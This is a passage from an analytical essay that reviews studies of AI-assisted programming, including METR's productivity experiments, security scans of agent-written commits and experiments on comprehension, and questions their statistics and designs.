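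In the September version, vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 such findings per 1,000 added lines, about four times the human-only rate and three times the collaborative rate. In the April version, the ratios were about nine and five. The vibe-coding rate had since fallen and the human-only rate had risen by half, so it would be unwise to treat any of these ratios as fixed.

A Semgrep finding isn't necessarily exploitable. A third of the findings in the September data came from a rule about GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on a project. The rule flags projects that refer to someone else's job by a label such as "v4", because the job's owner could later attach that label to different code. That risk is real, but different from a flaw that lets a stranger into customers' accounts. Another 13% concerned JavaScript code that builds file paths from uncleaned input, which is harmless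 if no outsider can supply that input. Semgrep also misses faults that match none of its patterns, such as a password-reset link that lasts too long.

The overall rate raises a more serious doubt. It was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits supplied very few of the lines. Call their share *v* and suppose that all other lines came from human-only commits. Then:

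0.47*v* + 0.12(1 − *v*) = 0.13

This gives *v* = 0.01 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9%. If some of the other lines came from collaborative commits, the share is lower. Rounding in the published rates could raise it to nearly 6% at most.

Yet 41% of sessions were vibe coding and only 25% were human-only. Based on the published rates, human-only commits contained at least 34 lines for every line in a vibe-coded commit, or at least 16 after allowing for rounding. People do not type that much more than agents. The most likely explanation is that some human-only commits were very large and contained material nobody wrote by hand, such as copied libraries, data files or code generated by another program. The tool would count this material as the person's work.

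The April data support the same conclusion. By the same calculation, vibe-coded commits contain at most about 4% of the added lines, but the researchers credited agents with 55.8% of all committed lines. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 55.8% is an average across sessions or the two calculations covered different sets of lines.

Bulk material lowers the rate of findings per line because it adds lines but few findings. If three quarters of the lines in human-only commits were data or generated files with no findings, the remaining quarter would have 0.48 findings per 1,000 lines, the same rate as vibe coding. A large copied file could also dilute the collaborative rate, since a commit with 30,000 copied lines and 50 from an agent counts as collaborative.

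Appendix E.5 of the September version doesn't settle this, because it breaks down the findings by rule and type of weakness and gives no commit sizes. The breakdown by rule also reveals little about vibe coding. Vibe-coded commits contained so few of the lines that they can have produced only about a tenth of all findings, or at most a fifth, allowing for rounding. The prominent GitHub Actions warnings may have come mostly from other commits.

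The April removal rates also fit the dilution explanation. Vibe-coded commits removed 0.52 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.04 for human-only commits. Careless programming wouldn't explain that difference, but copied files that inflated the human-only line count would lower its rates of both added and removed findings. Baumann and colleagues suggest instead that vibe-coded commits involved more security-related changes. That could also be true, and it would make the comparison unfair for a different reason, because code that handles logins or runs commands has more for Semgrep to flag than a page of settings. After subtracting removals, the April rates were 0.24 findings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits and 0.04 for human-only commits.

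Nobody assigned these tasks at random, so vibe coding may also have been more common in new projects, among less experienced people or in languages for which Semgrep has more rules. A better study would exclude copied and generated files and compare commits by the same person in the same repository on similar work. For now, the fourfold gap is a reason to check delegated code for security faults, but it is weak evidence that people write safer code by hand. It is even weaker evidence on whether reviewing agent-written code makes it safer, because SWE-chat puts the agent-written code that people reviewed in the same category as the code they never opened.

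## Experiments comparing work with AI and without it

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a way of working from differences in the people and tasks involved, which session logs can't do. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so each condition gets roughly the same mix of skilled people and hard jobs, and is similar even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the condition is the likely cause.

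Random assignment can only isolate the effect of what is randomly assigned. In most of the experiments below, researchers randomly assigned access to AI and let people use it as they liked, without telling them whether to inspect the code before accepting it. The results therefore compare AI with no AI, and are only indirect evidence of whether Sanfilippo's tool users do better than people who only prompt.

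### A slowdown in early 2025

Early experiments found that AI saved programmers a lot of time on small tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a basic web server as quickly as they could, some with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the Copilot users were 56% faster, but object that such a task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

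Becker and colleagues at the AI evaluation group METR studied real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

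Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

That mistake is a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of modest savings. But the developers' estimate was off by a factor of only about 1.5, and an error of that size is too small to account for a claim like Sanfilippo's "hours instead of weeks".

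### What 19% means for a two-hour task

To estimate the effect, the researchers used this regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. *AI* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The constant *α* sets the baseline, *δ* describes how actual times rise with forecasts, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time when AI is allowed is exp(*β*) − 1, so a *β* of about 0.174 means a 19% increase.

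A task that would take 120 minutes without AI would therefore take about 143 minutes (120 × 1.19) with AI allowed, with an interval of 122 to 167 minutes. This interval is for the average effect, and a single task could fall well outside it.

The regression includes developers' forecasts because the coin flips happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A simple comparison of average times makes AI look worse, with tasks taking 34% longer when it was allowed. The regression corrects for this by comparing tasks with similar forecasts. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flips, so the flips couldn't bias them.

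Sixteen developers is still a small group. The interval became somewhat wider when the researchers also accounted for chance in which developers they had recruited. Its lower end was only +2% before that, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

### Careful readers on familiar ground

The AI condition mostly resembled hybrid programming. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI generated, and 56% often had to make major changes. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They didn't use AI at all in 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% figure measures the effect of being allowed to use it.

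The developers would still have been slower with AI if they had skipped reviewing its code. In the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, or 13 minutes of a 143-minute task. Without those minutes, the task would have taken 130 minutes, ten more than without AI. Skipping the review would also have produced worse code. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often get a feature's main function right but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

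The developers had to meet those standards in both conditions, because other people on their projects reviewed the changes. The researchers saw no obvious difference in quality between the pull requests from the two conditions, so the experiment gives no sign that the extra time led to better code.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew well. One developer who had never used Git hooks thought AI had saved three hours. These comparisons rest on small subsets of the data, but they suggest that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

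### The follow-up lost its keenest AI users

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | A two-hour task with AI allowed |
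|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 minutes (122 to 167) |
| 10 of the same people in late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 minutes (74 to 131) |
| 47 new developers in late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 minutes (102 to 131) |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no saving. But METR thinks the developers probably saved more time than these figures show, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were dropping out of the experiment.

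Some developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

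Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight would take nine hours each and the other two would take one hour each, cutting her total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she leaves those two out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%, even if they choose fairly at random which of the remaining eight she does with AI.

The tasks developers later held back were probably ones where AI helped more than average. Developers in the first experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them overall, so those tasks might only have *felt* faster with AI. But their forecasts did help identify the better tasks for AI, since it did not slow them down where they had predicted the largest savings.

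Measuring how long tasks took was also harder in the second experiment, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. The published results don't separate developers who read the agents' code from those who didn't, so the results can't be assigned to either prompt-only or hybrid programming. Both experiments predate the models that programmers were using by late 2026.

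### Code that somebody else has to extend

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for another person to change. Their experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. It had two phases, with different people in each:

1. One group added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. About half of them used AI, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor.
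2. The researchers randomly gave each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs to extend. All of them worked without AI.

In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to use AI. The AI group consisted of habitual users who preferred to work with it, and the no-AI group came from everyone else. The AI group included more Java beginners, which might have slowed it down, but the groups could have differed in other ways too. This result is therefore weaker evidence than METR's, although the sample was larger.

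Most of the AI users were probably hybrid programmers, since nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A few came close to prompt-only work, including one participant who approved Cursor's changes, asked it to fix any errors and "felt more like a product manager than a programmer".

The second phase produced no clear winner:

| Outcome | Extending code written with AI | Extending code written without AI | Difference and 95% interval |
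|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Average self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

CodeHealth is a static-analysis score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. It falls when code contains patterns that make it hard to understand, such as deeply nested conditions.

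These results are reassuring, but they don't establish that the two kinds of code are equally maintainable. The interval for the difference in time ranges from an hour and a half saved to 38 minutes lost, on a job of two or three hours. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in this phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

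Random assignment in the second phase made the people who received the code comparable, but not the people who had written it. AI might have made the code worse while its users happened to be better programmers, or it might have raised the work of Java beginners to the level of the other group. After adjusting for Java skill and for how habitually people used AI, Borg and colleagues found a small CodeHealth advantage, about a tenth of a point, in extended programs that a habitual AI user had originally written with AI.

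CodeHealth is also a poor measure of how much code there is to maintain. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines in the first phase, while nobody in the no-AI group added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score in that phase. The score is an average across files, so it doesn't necessarily fall as a program grows, even though people may have to maintain everything in the program. Each program also received only one extension, which some participants considered very simple. Problems that build up over years of changes would not have had time to appear.

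### Security in 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on security, which Borg and colleagues did not measure. Of the 47 participants, two thirds of whom were undergraduates, 33 had access to OpenAI's Codex, which was then a code-completion model, not the agent of the same name. The other 14 worked without AI, but everyone could search the web.

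| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |

On a fifth task, in the programming language C, the groups did about equally well on security. In the database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code that an attacker could exploit by typing a database command where the program expected a name. Only 7% of the no-AI group did so, but that was one person out of 14.

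The evidence is less conclusive than the paper's abstract suggests. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security classes, the odds of a secure answer were 47% lower with AI. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 72% lower to 2% higher, which just includes no effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than people without them.

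Participants in Perry's experiment copied code from a separate AI window, as Sanfilippo did under his golden rule, but many did not inspect it. One received insecure code for signing messages, fixed a missing import, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when they passed. That is close to prompt-only programming, even though the participant moved the code by hand. In the AI group, 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. This fits the case for hybrid programming, though people who knew more about security were probably also more likely to edit.

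AI models have improved so much since 2022 that these percentages are almost useless for judging the security of AI-written code today. The finding about confidence may be less outdated. On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

### Learning a new library

A hybrid programmer has to understand code well enough to judge it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects that understanding when programmers learn something new. They randomly divided 52 people into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the participants had used Trio before. One group could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

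The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though Techzine reports the difference as 17 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people in it spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four people in the group without AI didn't.

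The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. They also scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, from 1–3 years to 7 or more. Sanfilippo had doubts about young programmers delegating, but experienced ones can also miss out on learning an unfamiliar tool.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

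| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
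| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first row is the closest to prompt-only programming, and the last three are forms of hybrid programming. Programmers in those three rows scored about as well as the no-AI group or better, which suggests that using AI doesn't have to hurt learning if people use it to understand the code. But the 86% comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use AI themselves, and someone who asks follow-up questions may be a better learner with or without it.

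Most of the AI group did some kind of hybrid work. Of the 25 people with usable recordings, 21 asked the AI for at least one explanation, and nine never had it generate code. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more, since people can use them with less thought, but did not test one.

Participants also had little reason to learn, because they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what they would remember a month later, or whether those who did badly would catch up after using the library at work.

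### Who works without AI in an experiment

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating like this makes the measured gap between the groups smaller than the real one. If 30% of a no-AI group scored like AI users, a real gap of 17 points would shrink to about 12.

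Even when everyone obeys, the people in these no-AI conditions are mostly not non-AI programmers:

| Experiment | Who worked without AI |
|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | The same developers who could use AI on their other tasks; 93% of them had used LLMs before |
| METR | Developers still willing to give up AI on about half of the tasks they submitted |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | People who were not both habitual users and keen on AI, including some who had never programmed with it |
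| Perry and colleagues | Mostly students, before AI assistants were common |
| Shen and Tamkin | People who had tried AI coding tools at least a few times |

A developer in METR's second experiment compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Timing such developers without AI would show how much they depend on it, but not how quickly a committed non-AI programmer works. That programmer has kept practising, has tools that suit working by hand, and may know the code in far more detail than someone who normally delegates.

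This difference could grow over time. Becker and colleagues warn that programmers' unaided skills may weaken as they use AI more. If AI users become slower without it, the measured time savings from AI will grow even if the tools don't improve. The experiments would still correctly measure what those users lose without AI, but they would overstate the users' advantage over programmers who never adopted it.

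Programmers who refuse AI on principle are unlikely to volunteer for these experiments, which partly study how participants work with it. METR's second experiment was also losing people who wouldn't work without AI. That leaves mostly people who are willing to work either way.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might bring back some of the enthusiasts. Higher pay can't solve the problem of studying non-AI programmers, because researchers can't randomly assign someone years of practice without AI. They would have to recruit people who already work that way and give them the same tasks as hybrid programmers. The groups would still differ in other ways, as they did in the first phase of Borg's experiment.

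That experiment had the most realistic no-AI group of the five. More than a third of the people eligible for it had never programmed with AI. But one participant usually relied on LLMs and, after managing without them, wondered whether they were as valuable as expected.

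## Experiments comparing agents with chat and suggestion tools

Some experiments let everyone use AI and vary how much of the work it does. They come closer to testing prompt-only against hybrid programming, and researchers don't have to find people who are used to working without AI. But participants still choose how much code to read, so these experiments compare tools and only indirectly test the effect of reading the code.

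### Early results on completion and effort

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the first controlled comparison, run in April and May 2025. The 20 participants were students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent up to 40 minutes with Copilot and up to 40 with OpenHands, an open-source agent. Copilot suggested code in the editor and answered questions in a chat panel. OpenHands ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also available in Copilot's chat.

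Each task involved collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to a large existing project, or fixing a bug in one. Each student did the same kind of task with both tools. The researchers picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

Students solved five of 20 tasks (25%) with Copilot and 12 of 20 (60%) with the agent. Successful solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working, its tasks took 27.9 minutes, so students needed to give them less attention but didn't finish sooner. Someone with other work could do it while the agent ran, but one student reported "just kind of sitting there".

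Students did not write much more of the code themselves with Copilot than with the agent. Most pasted the task instructions into Copilot's chat, just as they did with the agent, and AI wrote most of the code. But with Copilot they had to install the right version of Python and run everything themselves, and one lost about eight minutes to this. Some of the agent's advantage therefore came from doing these chores, which have little to do with who writes or reads the code.

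Just over half of the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They also tended to prefer Copilot for future work, even though they had solved more with the agent. Three of the four researchers held positions at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so this preference, at least, went against the researchers' interest. The study is now mostly useful as an early result, because it had beginners use an agent with a model from February 2025.

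*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) ran a cleaner test by comparing two modes of the same product. It gave 24 developers the kind of tasks newcomers do to learn an existing program. Compared with Copilot's question-and-answer mode, its agent mode cut the average time by 61.7%, so a one-hour task would take about 23 minutes, and cut developers' reported workload by 57.4%. Correctness did not improve significantly, and the developers shifted from working with the AI to passively supervising it.

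### One game, with an agent or a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also tested whether people understood the code they had just produced. They recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks. The remaining 54 built a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a variation on tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a whole row or column, but not a diagonal. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was or how the game had ended.

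The students first took a 12-question quiz on web programming. The researchers then randomly gave them one of two tools, both based on GPT-4.1:

- **The agent** edited the student's files directly. It displayed each change, which the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done.
- **The chatbot** could not see the student's files. It answered questions about syntax with short explanations or generic snippets of at most five lines, and refused to write the game.

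Students had 50 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each game against 15 rules the students couldn't see, such as "Turns alternate between Player A and Player B". On a sample of 20 games, its scores agreed almost perfectly with those of one of the researchers.

Agent users met more of the rules and finished sooner. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because the files contained more of the game. Among chatbot users, students who had done well on the opening quiz built better games, but quiz scores made no clear difference among agent users, whose games nearly all scored highly.

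Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see except for the snippets in the questions. An LLM tailored the questions to each program.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
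| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |
| Average of the four types | 67% | 84% |

The second row has the most striking gap, but the task mostly tests memory. Agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could barely recognise their own programs. A person can still understand a program well without remembering which of two equivalent ways it uses to loop over a board. The third row is better evidence of understanding, because students could see the snippet and only had to explain it.

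The groups did equally well on the questions in the fourth row, which are closest to what a maintainer needs to know. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users learned how the game behaved without learning its code. With 27 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real gap of 15 points.

### Why the agent users' lead reversed

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games, this time all using the chatbot. They had to also let players win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols red and blue, and add a reset button. Only 16% of them had expected such a task. The researchers scored the results against 12 new rules.

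After adjustment for the opening quiz, agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, less than half a rule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers also estimated how this small difference arose:

| Route from the agent to the extension score | Percentage points | Rules out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the accuracy of the first version | +17.7 | +2.1 |
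| Through comprehension | −20.4 | −2.4 |
| Any other route | +6.5 | +0.8 |
| Total | +3.8 | +0.5 |

On this account, agent users started with better code but knew less about it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, agent users were behind instead of ahead. They take this as a sign that the agent users' lead came from their better first versions, not from better understanding.

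The reversal is weak evidence that using an agent makes people worse at extending code. The comparison adjusts for the accuracy of the first version, which the agent affected, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose Ana used the agent and Ben used the chatbot, and both games met 12 of the 15 rules. Nearly everyone with the agent scored well, so Ana's score is little evidence of her ability. Ben had to write most of his game, so he is probably a good programmer or a persistent one. If he then does better on the extension, his ability could explain it. The opening quiz corrects for some of this, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that helped Ben.

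The adjustment also removes a benefit. An agent user who starts the second task with a working game has it because of the agent, and someone choosing between the two tools would want to count that.

An accurate first version would also raise the extension score even if understanding made no difference, because six of the 12 extension rules fail automatically if the game can't place symbols or detect a win. A chatbot user who had run out of time before writing the win detection had to write it during the second task or lose those points.

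The estimate for comprehension has a similar weakness because students' understanding of their code was not randomly assigned. Those who understood it well may also have been better at extending any code. Random assignment supports only the estimate of the agent's total effect, which is close to zero and very uncertain. After losing the agent, its users showed no clear harm from their weaker understanding and little benefit from their head start.

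### Habits that went with understanding

Agent users differed in how they accepted changes. Many used more than one method, so the same person can appear in several rows:

| What the student did with a change | Students | Comprehension | Opening quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the change automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected it or edited the code by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
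| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Among agent users, those who accepted changes automatically had the lowest comprehension and those who accepted them file by file had the highest, even after the researchers accounted for the opening quiz. But only seven people accepted files separately, and they may have done so without reading them. They also scored below the chatbot users' average of 84%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that current ways of reviewing code may never replace writing it as a way to understand it, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from seven students.

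About 79% of the agent users' prompts copied the task's requirements, and students who sent such prompts averaged 65% on comprehension. Students who translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should change, averaged 74%. The paper describes copying as the worst habit, but the six students who asked the agent to explain the code did slightly worse, at 64%. People who asked for explanations did comparatively well in Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning, so perhaps these six asked because they were already confused.

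Agent users rated their own understanding lower, and the students' ratings matched their scores fairly well. One agent user rarely reviewed the agent's work despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Both groups still preferred the agent to the chatbot for future tasks, though they also liked the idea of switching between them.

### A fair version of Sanfilippo's method?

With the chatbot, as under Sanfilippo's copying rule, nothing entered the project unless the student typed or pasted it. In most other respects, the chatbot was much weaker than the chat tools Sanfilippo used. It saw none of the students' code and would not write a function of any length, while his tools could read large parts of his code and write whole functions. Five students tried to persuade the chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and one participant called it "totally useless".

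The limits were reasonable, because the researchers wanted one group to write its own code and a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce. But the chatbot users worked more like non-AI programmers with a good reference book than like Sanfilippo. The agent users, who mostly copied in the requirements and accepted everything at once, were fairly close to prompt-only programmers. Sanfilippo's method falls between the two. It would probably have produced better first versions than this chatbot did, but he would probably have understood the code less because he would have written fewer of the lines.

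*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested a chat tool without those restrictions. Of the 38 students, academics and software developers recruited, 35 finished. Each person wrote one short Java method alone and another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of a third. The model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode off. Every solution had to pass a set of tests before the person could go on, so the code written alone and the code written with the chat were similarly correct. This avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the zic-zac-zoe results.

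The researchers then planted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them by reading the code. The participants hadn't known they would be asked to do this.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the chat | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

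People using the chat saved about ten minutes of writing, but then spent half a minute longer looking for faults and missed about one more in every 12. They would have to search the same code about 20 times before the extra time cancelled out the saving. For short methods, the trade-off looks worthwhile unless one of the missed faults turns out to be serious. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs.

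People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Pasting code from the chat did not require these participants to inspect it, so Sanfilippo's rule depended on his habit of reading the code as well as on copying it.

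In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 graduate students added features to existing code with and without Copilot. With Copilot, they worked faster and their code passed more tests, while their comprehension scores did not differ. The sample is too small to rule out a modest loss of comprehension. But someone else had written most of the code in both conditions, so the students had less understanding to lose by not writing the rest themselves.

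### Scores for all three ways of working

None of these experiments scored security or maintainability, but *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (Aribe and Labastida, 2026) did. Fifteen professional developers and 15 students in the Philippines each completed three small programs, such as an inventory tool. They worked with no AI, with Copilot's suggestions, or only by prompting an LLM through ChatGPT. These conditions are close to Sanfilippo's three groups.

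| | No AI | Copilot | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | Baseline | 12% less | 27% less |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| Security weaknesses found by scanners | Baseline | 10% more | 22% more |

The index combines measurements such as the length and complexity of the code. The prompted programs had more duplication and more deeply nested conditions. Their most common security faults included accepting user input without checking it.

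If these figures are right, they support only half of Sanfilippo's claim, because the middle group produced better code than people who only prompted but worse code than people who used no AI. The middle group's advantage would be its balance of speed and quality. However, people assigned to work without AI in an experiment poorly represent people who always program that way.

There are also reasons to doubt the figures. The paper describes its design as quasi-experimental and reports rounded averages without their spread. It never gives the number of security weaknesses, so "22% more" could mean 11 instead of 9 or 122 instead of 100. The abstract reports that prompting was 12% faster than Copilot, but the results table implies about 17%. People in the prompting condition used a chat window, so no agent ran tests and fixed its own mistakes. They could also read the code, and many described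 checking it. I would treat the ranking as a plausible hypothesis and ignore the exact sizes of the gaps.

### Giving instructions and checking results

By July 2026 Sanfilippo was advising programmers to control the ideas and leave the code to the model. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that advice in 20 experiments with 737 people. The task was to get GPT-5 to write code that reproduced a picture of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, a guide compared the latest attempt with the target, chose whether to keep the latest change, and gave the next instruction. The guide was a person in one condition and GPT-5 in another.

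The first drawings directed by people and by GPT-5 were about equally good. Over the rounds, those directed by people came to resemble the target more closely, while those directed by GPT-5 got worse. People's instructions averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755, but limiting the model to short instructions didn't help. When people and GPT-5 took turns, the results got worse as GPT-5 directed a larger share of the rounds. Results were best when people gave the instructions and AI chose which version to keep.

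This is good evidence that human direction can improve a program even when the person sees only the result. But everything that mattered about these programs was visible on the screen, such as whether a giraffe's neck was too short. A password-reset page, by contrast, looks the same whether or not old links still work.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used tasks deliberately built to be beyond the models of 2025, with vague requirements or diagrams to interpret. The researchers discarded any that the models solved more than occasionally. Of the solutions by AI alone, 0.67% passed hidden tests, compared with 18.89% of those by people alone and 31.11% of those by people with AI. The near-zero score for AI alone results from the task selection, which makes the benefit from human involvement look even larger here. The gain that the 45 participants got from AI is more informative,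 but it comes from comparing hybrid work with work without AI, so it provides little evidence about delegation.

Hybrid programming also depends on people noticing defects in the AI's code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent whose output the researchers controlled. The code was correct, visibly failed a check, or had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and remained confident in the code. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

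A prompt-only programmer would also notice a visible failure, so supervision in these tasks often added little where it was most needed. The experiment had no group that wrote the code by hand, but Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that such a group would have caught more faults, because someone reviewing an agent's work has no original to remember. Their participants reported finding 59% of the faults they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code from the chat.

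### From students to professionals in late 2026

Agents' advantage in completing tasks has probably grown since these experiments. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released in the first half of 2025, and agents now finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Today's agents would make almost no mistakes on a test built around a small web game.

Better models may not restore understanding. People have less reason to look at code that works the first time, and a professional's agent may produce thousands of lines, compared with the 125 these students had. But the experienced developers Huang and colleagues observed planned the design themselves and gave the agent a step or two at a time. They should therefore know more about the program than a student who pastes in a list of requirements. Students who scored higher on the opening quiz also understood more of their code, whichever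 tool they used.

How much weaker understanding matters depends on whether the programmer can still use the agent. Balepur and colleagues took it away for the second task, but most professionals would ask it to add the reset button. For them, the extension result applies mainly when the agent is unavailable, forbidden by company rules, or unable to fix a fault. Those occasions may become rarer as models improve, but they are likely to involve the hardest problems, and programmers will have had less recent practice.

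Motivation may matter as much as the model. The students earned course credit for participating and only had to produce a game that met the criteria. Professionals who will be responsible for a program later have a better reason to read its code, though Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that this isn't always enough to make them do so.

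## Agent-written and human-written code compared

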